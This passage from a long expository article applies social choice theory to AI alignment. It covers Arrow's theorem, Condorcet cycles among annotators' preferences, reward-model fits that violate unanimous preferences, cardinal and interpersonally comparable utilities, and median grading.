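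Adding a compromise policy doesn't help, because every policy in the plane loses to another. The three people's ideals form a triangle, and no point lies on all three of the lines through its sides, so every policy is off at least one of these lines. The nearest point on that line is closer to the ideals of the two people whose ideals it connects, so they both prefer it and outvote the third.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott showed that a majority winner in this setting requires an unusual arrangement of preferences. If the number of people is odd and exactly one of them has the policy as her ideal, it wins only if the others can be paired so that the two people in each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. With three people, their ideals must lie on one line, which is a single scale again. With more people, a slight change in one person's ideal can break the pairing.

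Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if people prefer policies closer to their own ideal and there is no majority winner, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Whoever sets the order of comparisons could therefore reach a policy that everyone dislikes. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, add that measuring distance differently does not prevent cycles.

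A developer could settle each dimension separately, taking the median of people's ideal levels of caution and then of bluntness. This gives a definite answer that is hard for any one person to manipulate. In the example, the medians are (0, 0), which is Farah's ideal, but Gil and Hana both prefer Y. Majority decisions on each dimension can therefore produce a package that most people would reject.

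Weaker versions of single-peakedness in several dimensions quickly stop ruling out any preferences as dimensions are added. Elkind and colleagues study a version that applies only when an alternative lies between two others on every dimension. They prove that every profile with up to four alternatives satisfies it in two dimensions, and every profile with up to 16 satisfies it in three. So if a developer finds that annotators' rankings of four responses fit a two-dimensional map in this sense, the finding gives no information about whether majorities will cycle.

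### Arrow's theorem where preferences have structure

Majority rule's failure in two dimensions doesn't rule out some other rule that meets Arrow's conditions there. In economics, people's preferences usually have a lot of structure, but Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1979 why this is often not enough for any rule to meet those conditions.

Suppose people compare AI models that differ in speed and accuracy, and everyone wants more of both. Some comparisons are then settled, because nobody prefers a model that is both slower and less accurate. But consider a fast, careless model, a slow, precise one and one in between. People may rank these three in any order, depending on how they trade speed against accuracy. Such a set is called a free triple, and the proof works outwards from it:

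1. Arrow's theorem applies to the free triple by itself, so a rule that meets independence and the Pareto condition makes one person dictator over those three models.
2. Another free triple that shares two models with it also has a dictator. This must be the same person, because two people who disagree about the shared pair can't both get their way.
3. If chains of overlapping free triples link all the pairs on which people can disagree, one person dictates over all of them.
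4. On the remaining pairs everyone has the same preference, so the Pareto condition gives the dictator his way there too.

Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite used the term "saturating" for domains with these chains. Their theorem assumes that everyone has the same set of possible preferences. It does not apply to single-peaked preferences on one scale because they contain no free triples.

According to Le Breton and Weymark, some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds on the economic domains of interest, except where the alternatives lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2005), in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, describe extensions to both private and public goods. Barberà and colleagues report that slight changes to the assumptions sometimes avoid full dictatorship, but the resulting rules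 usually leave some people as dictators over some of the alternatives.

Le Breton and Weymark (2000), in *Social Choice with Analytic Preferences*, proved that Arrow's conditions for rankings still conflict when people judge policies by distance from an ideal and policies vary along more than one dimension. They also found that versions of the conditions adapted to choosing winners are compatible if the choice is always from a continuous region of policies. That could help a developer who adjusts continuous settings, but not one who compares a short list of sampled responses.

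### Does a restricted domain exclude people?

If majority rule works only because the developer has excluded some rankings from the domain, people who hold those rankings can fairly object that the developer has not solved the problem of combining everyone's views.

A domain represents what the designer knows about people's preferences before asking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie, when it is already known that each cares only about the size of his own slice. A rule for them can leave out the case of someone who wants a smaller slice without ignoring anyone's actual preferences.

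This reply is sound when the developer knows the restriction holds, but it fails when he assumes it for convenience. The way he collects feedback can hide the difference. Suppose he uses a slider to ask people only for their ideal level of caution. The three people who rank the levels 1, 3, 5; 3, 5, 1; and 5, 1, 3 would enter 1, 3 and 5. The median is 3, even though two of the three prefer level 1 to level 3. He has treated the third person, who hates half-answers, as if she ranked the levels 5, 3, 1, and he can't detect the mistake from the data.

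How much the restriction excludes also depends on whether the scale is fixed. Barberà and colleagues point out that a fixed scale rules out some rankings for everyone. If any scale will do, each person may hold any ranking, and only some combinations are inadmissible. For instance, any two of those three rankings fit some scale, but all three together do not. Allowing any scale is fairer to individuals, but the developer can't know whether majority rule will work until he has the rankings, and he can't choose a phantom in advance without knowing the scale.

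He could instead accept every ranking and use another rule when majority rule produces a cycle. This excludes nobody, but the combined rule covers every profile, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. If the fallback is the Borda count, the combined rule violates independence on the same two profiles as Copeland's rule, because A and C tie in the cycle but C ranks above A in BAC, CAB, BCA. Independence still holds between profiles where majority rule gives a ranking, so how much he loses depends on how often real preferences cycle.

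## Do preferences about AI behaviour fit a restricted domain?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often annotators' majority preferences between a model's responses form Condorcet cycles. The evidence is indirect and comes from probability models, elections and mathematical work on the preferences that a reward model can represent.

### When scores can match every majority

Liu and colleagues proved that if no pair of responses is tied, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. No scores can match a cycle. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that decrease from the top of that ranking to the bottom match them.

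A developer can check for cycles by looking at three responses at a time. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If a majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If a majority prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one.

The theorem is about which scores exist, but training may not find them. In the typo example, the majority preferences contain no cycle, yet the standard fit puts B above A. So even if cycles were rare, a developer would have to change the training method to benefit from that.

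### Cycles among random rankings

Liu and colleagues also calculated how likely cycles are if people's rankings are random. In the simplest version, each annotator independently draws one of all the possible rankings with equal probability. With at least three annotators and n responses, the chance of at least one cycle is then at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that don't depend on the number of annotators.

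Cycles become harder to avoid as the number of responses grows. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these (1 in 18) produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely and 30 responses are divided into groups of three, the chance that none of the ten groups contains a cycle is (17/18)^10, or about 56%. With 300 responses, it is about 0.3%. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower still, because this calculation ignores cycles that run across groups.

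In this theorem, the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* says the number of annotators does, but adding annotators can make a cycle less likely. Liu and colleagues' more general version uses the Luce model, in which responses have different weights and annotators tend to rank heavier ones higher. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The chance of a cycle is 1 in 30 with three annotators and practically zero with 1,001. Each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring A to B, 67% of preferring B to C and 75% of preferring A to C, so the majorities in a large panel will almost certainly have these same preferences, which don't form a cycle. The general theorem allows for this because its constants depend on the number of annotators.

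In the Luce model, a cycle among responses of unequal weight arises only by chance, when the panel is small. Everyone in the model draws from the same weights, so it has no groups of people with different values. If a third of the population holds each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the cycle remains however many annotators the developer hires. Liu and colleagues' theorem does not establish how common such populations are. They also found by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of the six rankings of three responses are cyclic, but this figure treats every mix as equally likely, which is not true of real populations.

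A cycle also doesn't always matter. If a developer samples 300 responses, a cycle among three terrible ones still counts under the theorem, even if no trained model would ever give them. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, one response beats each of the others by majority, and the cycle is among the responses it beats.

### Elections and deliberation

Elkind and colleagues cite five studies, published between 1970 and 1998, that suggest cycles are rare in real elections. One of them, by Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman, covered 36 elections. But cycles do occur in large electorates. In 2001, Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported one among Danish voters.

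Elections are an imperfect guide to reward learning. They usually have a few candidates and many voters, and the candidates can often be ordered from left to right. For each prompt, a developer may have many responses but only a few annotators, and the responses have no party affiliations to help order them.

People's preferences may also come closer to being single-peaked if they discuss the issue first. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in a 2013 study of Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens answers the same questionnaire before and after reading briefing material and discussing the issue in small groups. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on one common scale. This share is two thirds for the three annotators in the cycle.

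The share rose after deliberation, and rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more about what to do, so the change was in how they organised the options.

A high share of single-peaked preferences makes cycles unlikely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose 99 people rank three levels of caution, from best to worst, as 1, 3, 5, another 99 rank them 3, 5, 1, and two rank them 5, 1, 3. All but two of the 200 have single-peaked preferences, but level 1 beats 3 by 101 to 99, 3 beats 5 by 198 to 2, and 5 beats 1 by 101 to 99. This cycle depends on the two large groups being almost equal in size, and it would disappear if five people moved from the second group to the first.

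Annotators normally work alone, so the study is not evidence about ordinary preference data. But it suggests that a developer worried about cycles could let annotators discuss a disputed prompt before ranking the responses.

### What AI datasets can show

Most preference datasets can't show how often majorities cycle because, as Halpern and colleagues note, they cover only a sparse set of comparisons. To find a cycle, a developer needs several people to judge the same three responses, but often only one person judges each pair. Cycles among single labels don't show that majorities cycle, because they can appear even when the majorities have none, as in the typo example.

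The closest published figure comes from *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which uses metrics rather than people as voters to compare language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each of six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length, can count as a vote for whichever model does better on it. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three metrics produces a cycle among three of the models.

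This is weak evidence about people. The criterion is easy to meet, because a single cycle is enough and there are 20 ways to choose three metrics out of six. With 50 models, for instance, there would be 392,000 chances of a cycle in each subject. Metrics such as accuracy and speed also conflict by design, whereas annotators share many standards.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses a better dataset, from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements for groups of people deliberating about a topic. The dataset contains 2,710 elections, in each of which five people rank the same four statements. Researchers could count cycles in these rankings directly, though with only five people per election, some cycles would be due to chance.

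### Preferences that add up features

The restriction closest to how reward models work is linear social choice, which Luise Ge and colleagues introduced in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. A language model represents each response as a list of numbers, called features. A simple reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta_1 x_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d x_d(y)$$

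Ge and colleagues assume that people judge responses by the same criteria but weight them differently. The developer has to combine their rankings into one that a single set of weights could produce.

With one feature, this restriction is severe. If three responses have feature values of 0, 1 and 2, a person can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order, so four of the six possible rankings are excluded. Majority rule can't produce a cycle when the only two rankings allowed are opposites.

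Cycles return when there are two features. For example, responses A, B and C could lie on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with three annotators' weights pointing at 20, 140 and 260 degrees. Each annotator's score for a response is the cosine of the angle between the response and the annotator's weights.

| Annotator's direction | A (0°) | B (120°) | C (240°) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.94 | −0.17 | −0.77 | ABC |
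| 140° | −0.77 | 0.94 | −0.17 | BCA |
| 260° | −0.17 | −0.77 | 0.94 | CAB |

This is the original cycle, although every annotator has perfectly linear preferences.

With more features, the linear assumption excludes even fewer rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues show that d features allow any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the responses' features happen to line up in some special way. The text embeddings in their main experiment have 768 features, so they allow any ranking of 769 responses, which is more than any annotator will rank for one prompt. For a single prompt, the linear assumption therefore normally rules out no rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies in full.

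The assumption does restrict rankings across prompts, because one set of weights has to rank the responses to all of them. This may rule out the ranking that a good rule would choose, even though the assumption is too weak to prevent cycles.

### How a fitted reward can overrule everyone

When each response can have any score, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count and so satisfies the Pareto condition. Ge and colleagues proved that a fit with linear rewards can violate that condition.

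*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this happens with just one annotator and three responses. Suppose the two features are accuracy and politeness, and the annotator gives politeness a weight of 1 and accuracy 0.5. Training can set the reward model's weights to any values whose squares add up to 1.

| Response | Accuracy | Politeness | Value to the annotator | Fitted reward |
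|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator ranks the responses A, C, B. The fitted reward model ranks them A, B, C because it puts a weight of about 0.998 on accuracy and only 0.06 on politeness. A is far more accurate than B and C, so a high weight on accuracy reduces the loss on both comparisons involving A. The fitted model's loss on those two comparisons is about 0.40 lower than that of a model whose weights point in the same direction as the annotator's, while its loss on the comparison of B and C is about 0.07 higher. The second difference is small because B and C are so similar that no permitted weights could score one much higher than the other.

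Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget, which goes mostly to long or frequent comparisons. Developers don't usually fix the size of the weights, but disagreement among annotators also keeps them small. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, scoring either one far above the other would add heavily to the loss.

For example, let responses A, B, C and D have features (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.005). Two thirds of annotators give the two features weights of 1 and 4, so they rank the responses A, B, D, C. The rest give them weights of −1 and 0 and rank the responses D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C, but the Bradley-Terry fit has weights of about 0.34 and 0.19, which put C above D. The fit also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking, although weights of 1 and 4 would.

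Ge and colleagues use a similar arrangement of six responses to prove that the failure extends to a broad class of convex loss functions. (The printed proof contains a mistake in one set of weights, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that it is fixable.)

The proof is less alarming than it sounds, because the two responses in these constructions are nearly identical. Their scores barely differ, so training would change the probability of each by almost the same factor. But Nasipuri and colleagues found the same failure in real data. They took 500 elections at a time from the Habermas Machine dataset and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward to all 2,000 statements. The fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.71% of the other majority preferences, after they had dropped enough pairs to break any cycles.

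The smaller figure, 2.24%, is more informative. A fit without features would also go against some majorities, because the Borda count does, but it would not go against a unanimous preference in complete rankings like these. The 2.24% must therefore come from the shared features or from imperfect training.

### Rules that respect unanimous preferences

Training on each pair's majority choice does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that this restores the majority ranking whenever one exists and some set of weights can produce it. But every linear rule that uses only majority choices violates the Pareto condition for some profile. If no weights produce the majority ranking, the rule has to reverse at least one majority preference. Because it doesn't use the size of each majority, it may reverse a unanimous preference.

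The proposed alternative is a version of Copeland's rule. The developer first rules out any weights that go against a unanimous preference. The developer then gives first place to the response with the most majority wins among those that some remaining weights can put first, fills second place in the same way, and so on. This rule meets the Pareto condition and returns the majority ranking when it is available. It always puts a response first if more than half of the annotators do, and a winning response can't lose by moving up in someone's ranking. For m responses, it requires solving on the order of m² linear programs, which are standard optimisation problems.

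The guarantees depend on everyone's preferences being linear in the chosen features. If no set of weights respects every unanimous preference, the method can't even fill first place. It also becomes less useful as the panel grows, because a single dissenter removes the protection for a pair. Like Copeland's rule, it still violates independence.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption of linear preferences. They add a correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the Pareto condition and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. The corrections work only for responses in the dataset, so a developer would deploy just the linear part. A version that also penalises mistakes in the linear part reversed 0.44% of unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the others in the Habermas Machine data. These figures, like those for the Bradley-Terry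 fit, describe the data used for fitting, so they don't show how well either reward would rank new statements.

### More flexible models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model does not guarantee a remedy. For rewards that are polynomials of any degree k in the features, they construct k(k + 1) + 2 responses on which a fit to three annotators' rankings violates both the Pareto condition and majority consistency. That means 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for the Pareto condition with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters.

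Each result concerns a model fixed in advance and a dataset then built to defeat it. The results mean that a developer can't rely on a model's size to prevent this mistake, but they don't show that a large reward model would often make it on ordinary data.

Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the idea to written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A response could then get a lower reward than another despite being more helpful and less toxic. The Pareto condition matters more here because three principles will all agree far more often than a thousand annotators will.

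Their positive result concerns the data. A linear fit respects every unanimous preference, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. For the Bradley-Terry loss, a short calculation shows why. Write d for the difference between two responses' features, and let s be 1 if an annotator prefers the first and −1 if she prefers the second. The loss on that comparison is

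$$\log\left(1 + e^{-s\,\theta\cdot d}\right) = \log\left(2\cosh\frac{\theta\cdot d}{2}\right) - \frac{s\,\theta\cdot d}{2}$$

When we average over all directions, the first term depends only on the size of θ. The second term gives the best fit when the weights point in the annotator's own direction. When we sum over annotators, the best-fitting weights point along the average of their directions, unless these cancel out. If every annotator prefers x to y, the average direction also ranks x above y.

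The fit can still rank two options differently from the majority. Suppose two annotators care only about the first feature and a third cares only about the second, so the fit gives the first feature twice the weight of the second. If x has 1 more unit of the first feature than y but 3 fewer units of the second, two annotators prefer x, but the fit scores y higher.

Independence fails as well. If the third annotator starts to care about both features equally, she still prefers y to x, and the other annotators' preferences stay the same. But the average direction shifts towards the first feature, so the fit now ranks x above y.

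Developers probably can't get close to uniform comparisons in a space with hundreds of features, because a language model's responses vary much more in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest choosing or reweighting comparisons to make the data more even, but their guarantee covers only the idealised case.

### Hiding a cycle by leaving out features

A reward model can respond only to differences that its features record. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Jing Dong and colleagues study how this limit affects preference cycles. They split a reward model's excess loss, which is its loss above that of a perfect predictor of people's pairwise choices, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can match.

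Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two-to-one majorities that form a cycle. A reward model with only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same score. The second response beats one of them two to one and loses to the other two to one, so on average it ties with the pair. This leaves no cycle among the responses the model can distinguish, and the whole loss is embedding loss. A model with both features can give all three responses different scores, but no scores fit the cycle, so the whole loss is agreement cost.

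Dong and colleagues prove that, as features are added, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls or stays level, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays level. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be worse than one in between. In their tests on joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total of the loss and the cost was often lowest at an intermediate size.

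Extra features aren't harmful in themselves. In the example, the total loss is the same with one feature as with two, because the best fit gives all three responses equal scores either way. With unlimited data and no restriction on how the model turns features into scores, extra features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the scores need not depend on them. If an intermediate number of features works best, the cause must be a practical limit, such as too little data or restrictions on the scores.

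Leaving features out of a reward model is a poor substitute for a restricted domain in Arrow's sense. A domain restriction has to be true of what people want, and omitting features only keeps the model from recording some of their disagreements. A slider that records each person's ideal level of caution has the same limitation, because it loses the rest of their ranking.

### Preferences over a model's overall effects

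People could also compare whole models by their average effects. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the assumption that each person's utility is linear in the features. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses, and summarise it by how much its choices shift each feature compared with choosing at random. They call this list of shifts the model's impact:

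$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_d\left[d\left(\sigma(\theta\cdot d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here d is again the difference in features, θ is the model's weights and σ is the logistic function. A person's average gain from the model is then the sum, over all features, of her own weight times the impact.

Suppose the only feature is bluntness, and one response is always 1 unit blunter than the other. A model with a weight of 2 picks the blunter response 88% of the time, so its impact is 0.38. A user whose utility rises by 1 for each unit of bluntness gains 0.38 on average, while one whose utility falls by 3 loses 1.14.

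Utility is a complicated function of the model's weights but a linear function of its impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set. A developer can therefore use standard optimisation to find the model with the highest total utility, and can add constraints, such as a limit on how much any group can lose.

The change of view does not remove cycles. If responses differ in at least two features that can vary separately, the possible impacts include a small disc around zero. Three models with impacts at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on that disc produce the same cycle as before for the three annotators in the circle example. Wojtowicz and colleagues can still choose a best model because they add up utilities instead of counting majorities. In the bluntness example, a polite model has the higher total only if the second user's loss of 3 really is three times the first user's gain of 1, and neither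 user's ranking contains that information.

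## Do cardinal utilities remove the impossibility by themselves?

Cardinal utilities measure how strong each of a person's preferences is relative to their other preferences. To add up different people's utilities, a developer must also know how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds for cardinal utilities without some comparison of strength between people.

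### Sen's framework

Sen replaced each person's ranking with a utility function, which gives every alternative a number. A rule takes one utility function per person and returns a collective ranking.

The numbers may contain more than anyone means by them. If annotator 1 gives A 10, B 9 and C 0, she has put C far below B, but the figure 10 may mean nothing in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares multiplying everyone's utilities by ten to measuring a length in different units. Sen's solution was to specify which changes to the numbers carry no information, and to require that the rule return the same ranking before and after any such change. For cardinal utilities without comparability, these changes are

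$$U_i' = a_i U_i + b_i, \qquad a_i > 0$$

where each person i can have a different multiplier and a different constant. Annotator 1's gap between B and C is nine times her gap between A and B, and it remains nine times as large on any of these scales. But we can't say whether it is larger than annotator 2's gap between B and C, because changing a₁ alone can make it as large or small as we like.

Arrow's other conditions carry over easily. Independence now lets the collective ranking of x and y depend on everyone's utilities for x and y, which seems less restrictive than letting it depend only on how each person ranks them.

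### Why the extra information disappears

Cardinal utilities do not remove the impossibility by themselves. Suppose we have any rule that meets independence and ignores the changes above. Let U and V be any two profiles in which each person ranks x and y the same way in U as in V, though their utilities may be quite different.

1. For each person who prefers one of the two, choose the multiplier and constant

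$$a_i = \frac{V_i(x) - V_i(y)}{U_i(x) - U_i(y)}, \qquad b_i = V_i(x) - a_i U_i(x)$$

The multiplier is positive because both gaps have the same sign. For anyone who is indifferent, aᵢ is 1 and the same formula gives bᵢ.

2. After this rescaling, everyone's utilities for x and y in profile U equal those in V. By independence, the rule orders x and y the same way in the rescaled profile as in V.

3. The rescaling carries no information, so the rule also gives the rescaled profile the same ranking as U.

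4. The rule therefore orders x and y the same way in U and V.

So the rule's ranking of x and y can depend only on which one each person prefers. Since this holds for every pair, the rule is a social welfare function in Arrow's sense, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

The gap between two utilities is large or small only in comparison with another gap, which requires a third alternative. Multiplying annotator 1's utilities by 0.1 and adding 5 changes A from 10 to 6, B from 9 to 5.9 and C from 0 to 5. B is still much closer to A than to C, and that is the only sign of how much she dislikes C. Independence prevents the rule from using B's utility when it orders A and C.

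A developer who also gives up independence can use the cardinal information, for example by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best and then adding them.

| | Annotators 1 and 2, each | Annotator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B wins, but if the developer withdraws C and rescales, the gap between A and B grows from 0.1 to 1 for each of the first two annotators, and A wins by 2 to 1, even though nobody has changed their mind. As with the Borda count, the result depends on which other responses were on the list.

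### When the group has a utility function too

Sen's rules give the group only a ranking. Paul Samuelson conjectured that the impossibility would also hold if the group, like its members, had a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, which represents choices between gambles as well as between certain outcomes. For example, someone whose utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0 would take B for certain over an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, which has an expected utility of 8. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved the conjecture for continuous rules and showed that it fails if continuity isn't required.

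Continuity means, roughly, that a small change in people's utilities can't make the group's utilities jump. Independence here means that the group's utilities over a subset of the alternatives depend only on people's utilities over that subset, where zero points and units again carry no information. The 0-to-1 method violates independence, as the withdrawal of C shows.

Giving up continuity is a poor way for developers to avoid the impossibility. They can only estimate people's utilities, and under a discontinuous rule a tiny error in one annotator's numbers could change the result.

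Some theorems that seem to need only cardinal utilities still require comparisons between people. *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* shows that, under five assumptions, the group's utility must be a linear combination of its members' utilities. But this leaves the weights open, and setting them requires comparisons between people, because a weight of 1 on somebody's utility means nothing until we know the scale.

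### What each kind of comparison permits

In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue that the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem is to use richer information, including comparisons between people. The rules this makes available depend on what we can compare.

| What we can compare | Changes the rule must ignore | Rules this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own order | Any increasing change, different for each person | None without a dictator |
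| Each person's own gaps | A different multiplier and constant for each person | None without a dictator |
| Levels between people | The same increasing change for everyone | Maximin, leximin, the median |
| Differences between people | The same multiplier for everyone, different constants | Sum of utilities |
| Levels and differences | The same multiplier and constant for everyone | All those in the two rows above |
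| Levels, differences and ratios, with a common zero | The same multiplier for everyone, no constant | Those above, products, sums of powers |
| Only who is above or below zero | Any increasing change that keeps zero at zero, different for each person | Head count |

Maximin ranks alternatives by the utility of the worst-off person. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by looking at the second worst off, then the third, and so on. John Rawls defended a similar principle for goods such as income rather than for utility. A head count prefers the alternative that puts fewer people below zero utility, and one fixed person's preference breaks ties. The head count is crude, but it meets all of Arrow's conditions. If zero stands for getting no answer, a developer would count the annotators who think a response is worse than no answer.

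Ranking options by the product of people's utilities requires less comparability than its place in the table suggests. Multiplying one person's utilities by five multiplies every product by five, so the ranking stays the same and people's utilities don't need a common unit. Each person's scale does need a meaningful zero, and all utilities must be positive, so the rule can't handle every possible profile.

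Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, build this framework into a definition of alignment. They imagine an AI agent that takes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates, and call it aligned if it always maximises expected future welfare, with later welfare counting for less. Welfare is a power mean of the N people's utilities:

$$W_q = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

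With q = 1, the power mean is the average utility, which ranks alternatives as the sum does. As q approaches 0, it ranks them as the product does, and as q falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility. When utility levels are comparable, the paper's table of permitted rules lists only the lowest and highest utility and omits the median. The paper proves that a nearly optimal policy exists for any finite q if the agent can predict the effects of its actions accurately enough, but the designer still has to choose q.

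### Three rules and three winners

The choice matters even when every comparison is possible. Suppose Iris, Jon and Kate have these utilities for three policies, on a 0-to-10 scale that means the same for all of them.

| Policy | Iris | Jon | Kate | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 90 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 168 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

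The sum picks A, the product picks B and maximin picks C.

Changing the utility scales shows what each rule assumes. If we multiply only Kate's utilities by five, the sums become 24, 33 and 35, and C wins instead of A. The sum therefore depends on a common unit. If we add 10 to Kate's utilities alone, the order of the sums stays the same, but Kate is no longer the worst off under any policy, and the maximin choice switches from C to A. Adding 10 to everyone's utilities doesn't change the choice under either rule, but A now has the highest product, because the product depends on where zero is.

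Which rules remain possible therefore depends on how much the developer assumes about the utility scales. If only differences in utility are comparable between people, little choice remains. Caradonna and Raines (2026) prove in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that a planner who uses a common unit and otherwise follows Arrow's axioms must add utilities. If levels are comparable too, more rules satisfy Arrow's conditions, including ranking policies by the utility of whoever is best off.

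Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers narrowed these options in 1978 by adding conditions. The rule must treat people alike and meet a stronger Pareto condition. It must not always follow the preference of the person who will be best off anyway, and people who are indifferent between all the alternatives must not affect the ranking. If levels and differences are comparable but zero has no special meaning, only leximin and the sum remain, apart from different ways of breaking ties in the sum. In the example, this rules out B, but the developer must still choose between A, which is very good for two people and bad for Kate, and C, which is mediocre for everyone. He already has all the information about their utilities, so measuring utility further will not settle the choice.

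Sampling does give him a practical reason to hesitate over maximin. If he asks 1,000 people out of a million, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula gives a probability of more than 98% that the sample average is within half a point of the true average. But the chance that the sample includes the single worst-off person is 0.1%.

### Grades instead of utilities

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that a rule can escape Arrow's theorem with purely ordinal information if people grade the alternatives instead of ranking them. "A is good and B is acceptable" and "A is good and B is terrible" both rank A above B, but they are different opinions. Grades still carry no cardinal information, since they don't specify whether the step from acceptable to good is as large as the step from poor to acceptable.

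The simplest such rule is median grading, which orders alternatives by their middle grade. The three annotators in the original cycle might give these grades:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | poor | acceptable | acceptable |
| B | good | good | poor | good |
| C | terrible | acceptable | good | acceptable |

B comes first, and A and C tie. With an odd number of annotators, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. The order of two responses depends only on their grades. If everyone grades A above B, A has the higher median. No annotator is a dictator, because if one annotator grades A above B and everyone else gives the same two grades the other way round, B has the higher median.

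Balinski and Laraki's own rule, majority judgment, uses more of the grades. To break a tie, it removes the median grade from each tied response and compares the medians of the remaining grades. If two grades are in the middle, it uses the lower one. A is left with excellent and poor, and C with good and terrible. Poor is better than terrible, so A finishes second.

Arrow accepted late in life that letting voters grade options allows possibilities he had excluded. In a 2012 interview, he described voters who call one option very good and another bad, and said this way of voting was "not included in my theorem".

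The escape depends on people using the grades in the same way. Suppose annotator 1 is so easily pleased that her "good" means what the other two would call poor. In their terms, B's grades are poor, good and poor, so its median drops to poor and it falls from first place to last, even though her ranking of the three responses has not changed. Balinski and Laraki say that voters need a "common language" of grades, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they never define this precisely. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for each grade may differ widely, a list of grades contains no more information than a list of rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

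Morreau's reply is right about the logic. A shared grade compares levels between people, so median grading belongs in the same row of the table as maximin. But median grading requires much less than a numerical scale does. A developer who defines "terrible" as "could seriously injure someone who followed the advice" has a reasonable chance of getting different annotators to apply similar thresholds for that grade, though "good" is harder to define.

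### When the population can change

All of these rules compare alternatives for a fixed group of people. Some decisions also affect who will exist, and new impossibility theorems apply to those decisions even with full comparability.

Adding up utilities leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If a million people each have a utility of 100, their total is 100 million. If 200 million people have lives barely worth living, with a utility of 1 each, their total is 200 million, so the sum ranks the second population higher.

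Critical-level utilitarianism avoids this by subtracting a fixed amount c from each person's utility before adding. With c = 2, the first population scores 98 million and the second −200 million. But adding 1,000 people with a utility of 1 lowers the total by 1,000, while adding five people in agony, with a utility of −100 each, lowers it by only 510. The rule therefore ranks adding the five people in agony above adding the 1,000. It also needs more information than any row of the table provides, because doubling everyone's utilities while c stays at 2 can change the ranking.

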